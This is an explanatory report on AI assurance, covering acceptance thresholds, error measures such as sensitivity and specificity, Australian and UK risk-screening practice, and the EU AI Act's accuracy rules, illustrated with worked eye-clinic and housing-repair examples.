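# AI Assurance: Testing Whether an AI System Is Fit for a Given Use

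## What it means to assure an AI system for a use

AI assurance means establishing whether an AI system is good enough for a particular job and showing the grounds for that judgement to the people who must rely on it. The job might be picking out eye photographs that a specialist should see, ranking households for public housing, or comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Before any test, someone writes down what the system will do, who will use it, whom it will affect, under what conditions it will run and how well it must perform. The assurer tests the system, compares the results with those terms, and argues that it will or will not do as well in real use.

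An acceptance threshold is a pass mark fixed before the test, so that the system has a real chance of failing. An organisation that chooses its pass mark after testing can nearly always find one that its system has already met. The EU's AI Act requires thresholds to be set in advance for high-risk systems. A pass covers only the use specified in writing. Software that is good enough to tell a doctor which photographs to look at first may be nowhere near good enough to decide, without a doctor, which patients can go home.

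Most of the method is older than AI. The word "assurance" came from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and the template for an assurance report in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) still draws on business accounting. System safety engineering developed around missiles and aircraft. The US military issued its general standard for it, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. Engineers list the conditions that could lead to harm, judge how likely and how severe each harm would be, and reduce the risk until someone in authority accepts the remaining risk. Medicine supplied trials and much of the arithmetic. Since 1976, US law has required makers of the riskiest medical devices to give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective under the conditions on its label. Armed forces have long tried out equipment before accepting it, and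 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) still describes evaluating how equipment performs under conditions that resemble operations in its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2026).

### Competing definitions

Safety engineers clearly influenced the definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Five of the paper's seven authors worked in the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The paper defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, while it operates within its defined scope and throughout its life. The definition covers both benefit and risk, so a harmless system that does its job badly is not assured. The word "unacceptable" allows for some remaining risk, because no complex system is free of it.

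Kapusta and colleagues deliberately prescribe no level of performance or risk that a system must meet. Developers set up the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, and a system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough and have accepted the case for it. This is a weakness, since undemanding stakeholders could accept a poor system. But it is hard to see how one document could have set those levels for every use. The US Government Accountability Office (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the department had 378 AI uses on record in February 2026, and automatic target recognition was only one of them.

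British defence rules partly fill the gap. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* requires confidence in a system to be proportionate to people's reliance on it, and the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. The amount of evidence therefore rises with the stakes, though the MoD offers no scale for it.

UK civilian departments have their own framework, set out in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025). Boban wrote it for the Cross-Government Testing Community, and testers from several departments reviewed it. Kapusta and colleagues call any test, survey, audit or simulation an "assessment", but Boban separates testing, evaluation and assurance. However, Boban distinguishes testing from evaluation in two inconsistent ways. In the first, testing covers the whole system, including its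 data flows and interfaces, and evaluation covers the AI model inside it. In the second, testing generates evidence and evaluation interprets it. Measuring a model's error rate is therefore evaluation under the first definition and testing under the second.

The second reading is more useful because it separates the facts from the judgement. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, make the same distinction between testing, which generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation, which judges that data against stated criteria. They treat the decision to field the system as separate from both. Whoever makes that decision also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation.

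Boban's framework adds a written target for each measure at the planning stage, such as a maximum error rate or response time, and each department chooses its own values. Kapusta and colleagues treat such targets only in general terms. The framework's main definition of assurance, confidence that systems are "safe, fair and accountable", also makes fairness and accountability part of the goal. It omits usefulness, which appears only later in a long list of quality attributes.

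The accountants' influence shows in the UK science department's definition of AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Including communication matters because a sound test is of little help to a buyer or regulator who never sees it. But the definition specifies neither a use nor a criterion, and trustworthiness is hard to test without a specific task. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the department conceded that technical standards were still developing, so it was unclear what standards AI systems and those assuring them should meet. The Prime Minister has since split the department's functions among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

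Another UK government report describes assurance as checking whether systems "do what they claim, in the way they claim". This is more concrete, but checking a system against the claims made about it doesn't establish whether it suits a particular use. A product can do everything its vendor claims and still be unsuitable for the hospital that bought it.

Terminology is also unsettled in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

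### Right and wrong outputs

However assurance is defined, the evidence for it usually begins with a count of the system's right and wrong answers. In an example with invented figures, an eye clinic wants software that flags photographs of patients who need a specialist. The clinic runs the software on 1,000 photographs that experienced doctors have already read.

| | Patient needs a specialist | Patient does not |
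|---|---|---|
| Software flags the photograph | 90 (correct) | 45 (false alarms) |
| Software does not flag it | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity, which engineers often call recall, is the share of patients needing a specialist whom the software flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Software of this kind typically gives each photograph a score and flags everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so there are fewer misses and more false alarms. A target for sensitivity alone is useless, because software that flagged every patient would reach 100%.

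Overall accuracy is often a bad substitute. The software here is right about 945 of 1,000 patients, or 94.5%. But software that never flagged anyone would score 90% by being right about all 900 healthy patients, and it would miss everyone who needed help. Boban's sample scorecard includes a pass for meeting a 90% accuracy target, which software that flagged nobody would also meet at this clinic.

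Combining the same counts for everybody can hide differences between subgroups, the parts of the affected population whose results the tester reports separately. In one of Boban's illustrations, a model misses 5% of the cases it should catch in one group and 9% in another.

The result also depends partly on chance, because the clinic's 100 patients are a sample, and a different 100 might have produced 86 correct flags, or 93. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, given the sample size. For 90 out of 100, the usual 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, it would narrow to about 88% to 92%. Only 100 of the test's 1,000 photographs bear on sensitivity, and subgroups are smaller still. If 20 of those 100 patients belonged to one ethnic group and the software caught 18, the interval for that group would run from about 70%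 to 97%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling. It does not widen if the clinic has bought a new camera or if the doctors who read the original photographs made mistakes.

### From a result to a claim about use

Drawing a conclusion about next year's patients from the table takes some reasoning. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case (a structured argument, examined in a later section) into claims, evidence and an argument. The claim states what must hold for the system to be acceptable, for example that the software will catch at least 85% of the clinic's patients who need a specialist. The evidence is what testers have observed that bears on the claim, here the 1,000 photographs. The argument explains that those photographs can stand for future patients because they come from the same cameras, cover the same mix of ages and were assessed by the same version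 of the software. Confidence in a claim has no basis without evidence, and nobody can use test results that aren't tied to a claim. The worst case is probably the one that troubles Richard and colleagues most, where nobody has examined the argument linking the claim to the evidence, even though having both looks like assurance from the outside.

### Why ordinary acceptance testing falls short

For conventional software, that step is often short. Boban gives the example of a benefit for people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. The tester tries an applicant who meets both conditions, one who fails one of them, one who fails both, and one who earns exactly £20,000. If the program handles these correctly, the tester can be nearly certain that it will handle everyone else correctly, because a programmer wrote the rule down and the computer applies it the same way each time.

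The software that reads eye photographs derived its rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote, and its mistakes do not fall neatly at the boundaries where a tester would look. Kapusta and colleagues point out that a small change to the input can produce a chaotic change in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees the behaviour. One correct answer is therefore little evidence that the software will read the next photograph correctly. Testing the benefit program could give near-certainty, but here the tester can only estimate an error rate, with an interval around it.

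A second difficulty with learning from data is that a model can do well in training by memorising the examples, which is why Boban treats 99% accuracy in training and 85% on fresh data as a red flag. Fresh data from the same source may not be enough either. If the training photographs came from a hospital that rarely saw elderly patients, a test set from that hospital will have the same gap, and the software will pass. Kapusta and colleagues add that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

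Performance also depends on where the system is used. The CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) warned that AI systems may work well in a lab and fail in real conditions. This can happen even when the software's error rates stay the same. In the clinic above, 90 of the 135 flags were correct, or two in three. If the same software were used in a general screening programme where one person in a hundred needs a specialist, it would correctly flag 90 of every 10,000 people and wrongly flag 495, so about 15% of its flags would be correct. Staff who see that many false alarms may well stop taking the flags seriously.

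Specialist teams can miss failures that involve more than one specialty. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team that looks for familiar software vulnerabilities. Each team can pass the robot by its own criteria without considering that a doctored image could make the robot's vision system misread its surroundings and cause the robot to move dangerously.

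Older technologies share some of AI's testing problems. Nobody tests a large conventional program exhaustively, and blood tests have always been wrong a certain share of the time. AI is unusual in combining the statistical errors of a blood test with the frequent updates of software, so a carefully measured error rate may apply only to last month's version. The problem is worse for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that retains what it has done is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change.

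### Benchmarks and capability thresholds

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to rank models by score. Rankings are useful early on, when a buyer has too many candidates. The UK government has announced the AI Model Arena, a platform for its defence ministry that would assess up to 100 models at once on qualities such as reliability and robustness. The ministry would use the results to choose which models to test more comprehensively before deployment.

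Ranking first among 100 systems on a benchmark shows only that a system scored higher than the other 99. It may still miss too many patients for the clinic's purposes, or a cheaper model in tenth place may meet every threshold the clinic has set. The benchmark's tasks may also differ too much from the job, which is one reason that NIST's draft framework helps organisations build their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". A benchmark score can still count as evidence if the tasks closely resemble the intended use, but someone has to argue that they do.

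Leading AI laboratories also publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which they promise to take extra precautions. Reaching one is a reason to restrict the system or guard it more closely, whereas reaching an acceptance threshold counts in favour of using it. A capability threshold also applies to a model whatever its use, so it doesn't establish whether the model is fit for a particular task. A model far below any such threshold may be useless at reading eye photographs, and one that is dangerously good at breaking into computer networks may, with the right safeguards, be acceptable for sorting invoices.

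## Describing the use and deciding how much testing it needs

"AI for repair requests" is too vague to test. The software might answer tenants, book plumbers or pick out emergencies, and each job can go wrong differently. A usable description covers the task, the users, the people affected and the operating conditions. It also includes foreseeable misuse, how well the work goes today without the system, and how the software and staff will divide the work.

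The comparison with how the work is done today is probably the easiest part to skip, because teams often start with a product in mind. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), Australian federal officials must describe the problem without mentioning AI or any other solution, then list non-AI alternatives, which may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. Misuse is also easy to leave out. Kapusta and colleagues include foreseeable misuse in a system's scope of operations, which makes it hard for a developer to dismiss it as the user's fault.

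### An invented example: sorting repair messages

In an invented example, a housing office receives 20,000 repair messages a year, of which 1,000 (5%) are urgent. Staff spot 90% of the urgent messages and miss the other 100. They also wrongly flag 5% of the 19,000 non-urgent messages, causing 950 false alarms. A supplier proposes an AI tool to do the sorting, and the office writes this description of how the tool would be used.

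| Element | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | About 100 urgent messages a year wait in the routine queue because staff miss them. |
| Task | Mark each new message "urgent" or "routine". A message is urgent if someone could be hurt, or the building badly damaged, unless a repair team comes within 24 hours. |
| Role | The software takes over the sorting. Staff open urgent messages the same day and routine ones when their turn comes, up to ten working days later. |
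| Users | Office staff who book repairs, and a duty manager who watches both queues. |
| People affected | Tenants and their neighbours, including tenants who write little English or who describe a danger without recognising it. |
| Operating conditions | Text from email and the web form, spelling mistakes included, with more messages in cold weather. Phone calls and photographs are outside the scope. |
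| Foreseeable misuse | Tenants learn which words produce an urgent mark. Managers use the marks to refuse repairs or to justify a longer routine queue. |
| Results today | Staff catch 900 of 1,000 urgent messages and wrongly flag 950 of 19,000 others. |
| Alternatives without AI | A web form with tick boxes for gas, flooding and loss of heating, or a second member of staff who rereads routine messages. |

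The definition of "urgent" matters most for the later tests. If two testers disagree about whether a broken front-door lock is urgent, they will get different error rates from the same software and messages.

### How the software's role changes the evidence

Suppose the software catches 80% of urgent messages. If it takes over the sorting from the staff, the office will miss 200 urgent messages a year instead of 100.

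The office could have the software advise staff instead. Staff would still read every message on the day it arrived, and they would treat a message as urgent if either they or the software flagged it. If the software's misses were unrelated to the staff's, it would catch 80 of the 100 urgent messages that staff miss, leaving 20. But the misses would probably be related. For example, both could miss a message that mentions only "a funny smell in the kitchen". If the software missed every urgent message that staff miss, the office would still miss 100, and it could miss more if staff came to trust the software and read less carefully. There would also be more false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the non-urgent messages, independently of the staff's own mistakes, the number of false alarms would rise from 950 to about 1,850.

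To justify a takeover, the office has to show that the software alone does at least as well as the staff on messages like the office's own. For an advisory role, it has to compare staff who use the software with staff who don't, because the software's error rate doesn't show whether it helps them. An advisory role saves no reading time, so it has to reduce the number of misses, whereas a takeover could be worthwhile with the same number of misses if it freed enough staff hours.

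A takeover can also cause staff to lose the skills they need to check an AI system's outputs or step in when it fails, a problem Boban covers in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. The housing office would have to show that somebody could still sort messages during an outage, perhaps after two years without practice.

Software can also do less than either of these and only set the order in which staff read messages. If staff still read every message on the day it arrives, a mistake delays a message by hours instead of days. The office would then mainly need to measure how long urgent messages wait.

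### Preparing for assurance

Writing the description is part of what Kapusta and colleagues call the "prepare for assurance" phase. The phase starts with a need and an existing or proposed AI system meant to meet it. The developer then works through eight steps.

1. Open an assurance plan, with first objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the need: the setting, the current state, what is lacking and the desired result. The housing office would record its 100 missed messages here.
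3. Document the system, including its design, requirements, stakeholders, expected use and scope. Most of the office's table belongs here.
4. Record what is specific to AI, such as the models, the data, the reasons for the design, the way people and the AI will interact, and who will be accountable for the effects.
5. Define the claims. The top-level claim, the same for every system, is that it meets the paper's definition of assurance. The developer breaks this into narrower claims. The housing office might claim that the software catches at least as large a share of urgent messages as staff do, that this also holds for tenants who write little English, and that the repair teams can cope with the number of flags.
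6. Decide what kinds of evidence each claim needs, and how reviewers will examine and accept the case.
7. Assign the work, with roles, dates and resources.
8. Write the rules for monitoring, modifications and incidents after deployment.

Developers can go back and forth between the steps and point to existing documents instead of writing new ones. The most valuable feature is probably that steps 5 and 6 come before the main testing, for the same reason that a pass mark should be set beforehand.

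The phase begins with an AI system, so no step requires the developer to consider whether a simpler tool, such as a web form with tick boxes, would be enough. Kapusta and colleagues describe each step only briefly and acknowledge that practical use will require more detail. A developer could also complete all eight steps without learning even roughly how much testing the system needs.

### Screening in the Australian government

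Screening is a quick early look at the harm a proposed use could do, and it determines which uses need a fuller assessment. Fully assessing a spelling checker, for example, would waste time. Australia's federal government screens with a form called the AI impact assessment tool, released in December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to start the assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to put this into practice, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed.

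Officials first check whether the government's AI policy covers the use. It does if a failure could do more than insignificant harm, the AI would materially influence administrative decisions, it could significantly affect the public without human review, or its design involves personal data. The policy normally doesn't cover grammar checkers and similar incidental uses. If the housing office were a federal agency, the policy would cover its software because it meets the conditions on harm and personal data.

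The first four of the form's twelve sections make up the screening. In the first, officials record who is responsible, what the AI will do and what kind of technology it uses. The second covers the problem, the purpose, the alternatives without AI, the people affected and the expected benefits, with measures that officials can check after deployment. In the third, officials rate eight risks:

- worse access to government services
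- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping or demeaning portrayals
- harm to people, businesses or the environment
- loss of privacy
- security problems arising from the data
- security problems arising from the AI system itself
- damage to public confidence in the government

Each risk gets a likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and a consequence, from insignificant to severe. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes the levels. For harm, "moderate" means noticeable negative effects on the public, and "major" means significant harm with distress and potentially lasting damage. A matrix turns the two ratings into one. In the 2024 pilot's version, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, the five likelihoods ran from rare through unlikely, possible and likely to almost certain, and they combined with the consequences like this:

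| Consequence | Low risk if the likelihood is | Medium risk if it is | High risk if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | possible or lower | likely or higher | (never) |
| Minor | unlikely or lower | possible or higher | (never) |
| Moderate | rare | anything from unlikely to likely | almost certain |
| Major | (never) | unlikely or lower | possible or higher |
| Severe | (never) | rare | unlikely or higher |

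Only six of the 25 combinations are rated low, and a major consequence is never rated low, however unlikely it is. The medium rating is very broad, covering both a trivial glitch that is almost certain to happen and a disaster that almost never will. An official might reasonably call a missed gas leak a major consequence. If the housing software sorted messages on its own, such a miss would be at least possible and the rating would be high, but the official might call it unlikely if staff still read every message, which would lower the rating to medium.

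These ratings are of inherent risk, meaning the risk with only the existing, standard controls in place and without any new safeguards officials are planning. When officials are unsure or disagree, they choose the higher rating. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the rating for the whole use, so a use with seven low ratings and one medium is rated medium.

If every risk is low, the assessing officer can recommend ending the assessment there, but a second official must agree. If any risk is medium or high, the agency must complete the other eight sections, which cover matters such as fairness, reliability and privacy, or change the use until every risk is low, or give up the idea. The housing office would face the full assessment with either a medium or a high rating. A high rating would also require a board or senior executive to oversee the software. If the use went ahead, the office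 would have to report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least once a year.

Changing the use can be a good way to remove a danger, but it also gives a team a reason to describe its project as smaller than it is. The rules partly address this by requiring agencies to revisit the assessment whenever the scope or operation materially changes, though this depends on someone noticing the change.

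The word "threshold" has two meanings in this work. The Digital Transformation Agency calls the first four sections a "threshold assessment", referring to a screening threshold, the level of possible harm at which a use needs a fuller assessment. Elsewhere, its guidance uses "thresholds" to mean acceptance thresholds, the minimum values that data or a fairness measure should reach. The housing software can cross the screening threshold before anyone has built it, but only a test can show whether it meets an acceptance threshold, and the office must set that value first.

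### What the 2024 pilot found

Twenty-one agencies volunteered to try an earlier version of the form between September and November 2024. They reported 43 assessments, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 ended at screening and 14 went further. Agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. None of the 14 reached the end of the form or completed the legal review during the pilot. Some of the 14 were low-risk uses that agencies took further as an exercise. Only two of the 43 uses had a high rating.

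Agencies returned 23 surveys. In close to two-thirds of them, respondents said the form had helped identify risks that existing processes would have missed, and in about four in ten, they said the assessment had led to changes in the project. Filling in the form took five working days or less according to nearly 90% of the surveys, though most of the uses were simple.

Rating the risks was the hardest part. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named it as a challenge. The pilot form had officials rate each risk after allowing for mitigations, so they had to judge the risk and its mitigations in one step. The current form focuses on inherent risk in response to that difficulty.

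The pilot examined whether officials could use the form, but not whether their ratings were right. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that some agencies may have rated risky uses as low risk because their staff didn't know enough about AI's risks. This is a serious limitation because a use wrongly rated low skips the fuller assessment that might have exposed the mistake. The 22 assessments that ended at screening are therefore the most worth rechecking, but the pilot report does not indicate that anyone rechecked them. The form's earlier title, "Pilot AI assurance framework", also overstated its role. The Digital Transformation Agency renamed it partly because the form feeds into other assurance work and cannot replace it.

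### Other ways to match testing to risk

Australian states set the threshold differently. In Western Australia, the WA Government sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if any risk is still mid-range or higher after mitigations, if the money comes from a particular digital fund, or if the total cost exceeds $5 million. Rating risk after mitigations takes good safeguards into account, but it again requires the judgement that federal officials found so hard, and a project team is likely to rate its own safeguards highly. New South Wales has tried to rely less on judgement. iTnews, in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, reported that the state had replaced lengthy self-assessments with a process that sets the level of oversight automatically and could cut evaluation from days to under half an hour. That should make ratings more consistent, though a fixed set of questions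 can repeatedly produce the wrong rating for a use that its designers didn't foresee.

Boban's framework for UK departments relies on proportionality, which means testing as rigorously as the possible impact warrants. A team first classifies the system's risk, using factors such as legal rights, safety, the scale of use and the novelty of the technology, to guide how deeply it tests. High-risk systems call for "exhaustive testing" and possibly an external audit. Nobody can test learned software exhaustively, so in practice this has to mean more and harder test cases and more outside scrutiny. Low-risk systems get lighter checks that still cover every relevant quality.

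The Australian form makes it clearer when more work is due, and it leaves a written rating that someone else can challenge. The UK principle has no cut-off, so two departments with the same software could test it to very different depths. But it applies to every system, while an Australian use with a low rating skips the form's section on testing. The UK principle also lets a team concentrate on the particular danger. For the housing office, that would mean collecting many more urgent messages than arrive in an ordinary week, since only about 1 in 20 messages is urgent.

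## Choosing measures and setting the thresholds

The housing office has described what its software will do, but it still has to decide how well the software must do it. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026, sets out this requirement in paragraph 8. It does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on a rate, such as catching at least 92% of urgent messages.

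### What the AI Act leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare that level and the measures used. Accuracy here refers to a system's ability to do its job, which is broader than the share of right answers. The Commission explained this when it requested technical standards for the Act, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical analysis by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), researchers in Maastricht and Tübingen.

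Neither article gives a number or names a measure. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds that accuracy should be in line with the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That helps a little, since a provider could hardly defend a melanoma detector far worse than its competitors, but even the best detector on the market may miss too many melanomas.

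The high-risk rules have to be somewhat vague because they cover software in schools, police forces and MRI scanners. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are surely right that no single measure or pass mark would suit them all. Providers must at least justify their measures in the technical documentation and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. But a provider can choose a pass mark it already expects to reach, and an inspector would have no official figure to compare it with.

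EU law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The standard on accuracy is not ready, and its number has changed. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described draft prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness, with a final working-group version about to go to the Commission. By July, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed no general standard on accuracy among the major European drafts.

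Accuracy now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-4. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft will contain terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to include a minimum sensitivity for melanoma detectors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier draft to deal mostly with procedure, partly because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements.

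Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

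That leaves just under 16 months between the start of the German project and the first deadline. To save time, the standards bodies announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that an AI standard could skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry went well. Developers who want to be ready in 2027 will still probably have to choose thresholds without a finished standard, and they would have to choose the numbers themselves even with one.

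### Four choices in testing a melanoma detector

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the problem into four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what level to accept. Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, starting with an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Accuracy has the same weakness here as in the eye clinic example, because software that cleared everyone would also be 99.8% accurate if two in every 1,000 people had melanoma.

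**Measures.** Accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, even though a false alarm causes the patient some worry and another appointment, while a missed melanoma may go untreated. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, doesn't count misses at all. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is an improvement, because software that cleared everyone would score only 50%. But it also weights the two errors in a way that is easy to overlook. With two melanomas per 1,000 people, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 499 false alarms do. That weighting may be reasonable, but it results from how rare melanoma is rather than from anyone's choice.

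**Balance.** Developers often combine precision and sensitivity into one number called the F-score. Suppose one melanoma detector has 90% precision and 60% sensitivity, and a competitor has 60% precision and 90% sensitivity. Both have an F-score of 72%, yet the first misses four melanomas in ten and the competitor misses one in ten. Raising the formula's beta setting from 1 to 2 gives sensitivity more weight and changes the scores to 64% and 82%. Each miss then counts four times as much as a false alarm, although people often describe the setting as making sensitivity twice as important. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that outsiders can hardly work out a developer's priorities from such a score. They favour reporting each measure separately, but point out that the developer still faces the same choice when setting a threshold for each one.

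**Test data.** Developers usually split data into training and test sets by stratified sampling, which keeps proportions such as the share of women the same in each set. This becomes harder with every characteristic added. A developer can match the share of women and the share of Black patients and still have hardly any Black women in the test set. The split should also account for which device took each photograph. If a patient supplied several photographs, it may be better to put them all in the same set, because the clinic needs to know how the software will perform on new patients.

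**Acceptance level.** Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else depends on a family doctor noticing a suspicious mole. Software that replaces the dermatologist should do better than dermatologists, but a lower level may be enough if it only supports the family doctor. The same software could therefore pass for one group of patients and fail for the other.

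The paper calls all four choices "techno-normative", meaning that each builds a value judgement into a technical step. This claim is least convincing for test data. Testing on photographs from the wrong camera is a mistake, whatever anyone's values are. Deciding which patients the test must include in large numbers is closer to a value judgement, because a developer with a limited budget cannot study every group closely.

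### Ways to justify a number

The easiest threshold to defend is usually the current level of performance. The housing office's staff catch 90% of urgent messages, so software that takes over the job should catch at least 90%. But this depends on knowing how well staff do, and many organisations have never measured it. Missed messages usually come to light only when a tenant complains. Staff and software also have to be compared on the same messages, since those the staff handled may have been harder than those in the software's test set. And if the current service is bad, matching it is a low standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention the argument that software should meet a higher standard than the people it replaces, because its decisions may be harder to contest and its biases may affect more cases.

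Comparing a system with people also requires choosing which people. Requiring it to match the best person makes sense where a patient would otherwise see that person, but most housing offices can't have their best employee read every message. The best score among ten employees is also partly luck, especially if each of them sorted only a few dozen urgent messages. And the employee who misses the fewest urgent messages may simply flag anything doubtful, in which case a standard based only on that person's misses would ignore the false alarms.

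Another approach is to decide what rate of harm is tolerable and work backwards to a threshold. Suppose one missed urgent message in 20 leads to an injury, and the office's board will tolerate two such injuries a year. The software could then miss 40 of the 1,000 urgent messages, so its sensitivity would have to be at least 96%. This is probably the only serious option for a new service, where there is no current practice to match. But the threshold depends heavily on how often a miss leads to an injury, which is rarely known precisely. If one miss in ten did, the threshold would be 98%. The method can also reject software that would be an improvement. Software with 94% sensitivity would fail the 96% threshold, even though its misses would cause three injuries a year and the current staff's misses cause five. The board members who decide what is tolerable also probably don't live in the flats,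 so the risk falls on other people.

Expected cost puts misses and false alarms on one scale. The office decides how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, uses that ratio to add up the errors of the current service, and requires the software's total to be no higher. Only this approach makes the trade-off visible. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note the ethical objection that some harms, such as a patient's death, cannot be weighed against the efficiency of a health system. Anyone who sets a safety budget makes some such comparison, so the objection doesn't remove the problem, but it is a good reason to add limits that apply regardless of any savings.

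The method also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. A repair team can handle a few extra visits a week, but once its day is full, another false alarm delays a real repair, such as fixing a burst pipe.

The AI Act does not give a figure for these thresholds. A single figure from a regulator would save everyone the work of choosing one and let buyers compare suppliers on equal terms, but it would have to suit both a village landlord and a city with 100,000 flats. Suppliers would also have little reason to do better than the figure, and buyers might stop asking whether it suited their own tenants.

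These approaches can be combined. The housing office could use expected cost to find a starting point, then refuse any software that misses more urgent messages than staff do.

### The housing office's calculation

The supplier says the software will wrongly flag 10% of non-urgent messages, twice the staff's rate. How many urgent messages must it catch to make up for that?

Staff now miss 100 of the year's 1,000 urgent messages and raise 950 false alarms among the other 19,000. The software would raise 1,900. Let *w* be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, and let *s* be the software's sensitivity, so that it misses 1,000 × (1 − *s*) urgent messages. Measured in false alarms, the yearly costs are:

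- staff: 100*w* + 950
- software: 1,000 × (1 − *s*) × *w* + 1,900

The software equals the staff when the two costs are the same:

1,000 × (1 − *s*) × *w* + 1,900 = 100*w* + 950

Subtracting 1,900 from both sides and dividing by 1,000*w* gives:

1 − *s* = 0.10 − 0.95/*w*

*s* = 0.90 + 0.95/*w*

If a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, *s* is 0.90 + 0.019, or 91.9%. If it counts as much as 20, *s* is 0.90 + 0.0475, or about 94.8%.

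| False alarms as bad as one miss | Misses allowed per year | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 52.5 | 94.8% |
| 50 | 81 | 91.9% |
| 100 | 90.5 | 91.0% |

The software raises 950 more false alarms than the staff, so it has to catch enough extra urgent messages to make up for them. The more serious a miss is, the fewer extra catches this takes, and so the required sensitivity falls. The software needs 19 extra catches if preventing one miss is worth 50 false alarms, and 47.5 if it is worth only 20.

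If the weight is below 9.5, even perfect sensitivity would not be enough. Overall accuracy uses a weight of 1, so an office that relied on it would reject the software even if the software caught every urgent message. Balanced accuracy would require a sensitivity of 95%, because it uses a weight of 19 when there are 19 non-urgent messages for every urgent one. An office that chooses either measure is also choosing a weight, probably without noticing.

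The weight is a value judgement. Someone has to decide whether preventing one tenant from waiting up to ten working days with a dangerous fault justifies 50 needless same-day checks. Data can help, for example by showing how long a check takes and how often a delayed repair has led to an injury. But the staff who do the checks and the tenants who wait could agree on all of that and still want different weights.

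The threshold also depends on the share of messages that are urgent. If only 400 of the 20,000 were urgent, staff would miss 40 and raise 980 false alarms, while the software would raise 1,960. With the weight still at 50, the software would need a sensitivity of 94.9% instead of 91.9%, because it would have fewer urgent messages on which to make up for its extra false alarms. A national threshold of 91.9% would therefore be too lenient for an office with so few urgent messages.

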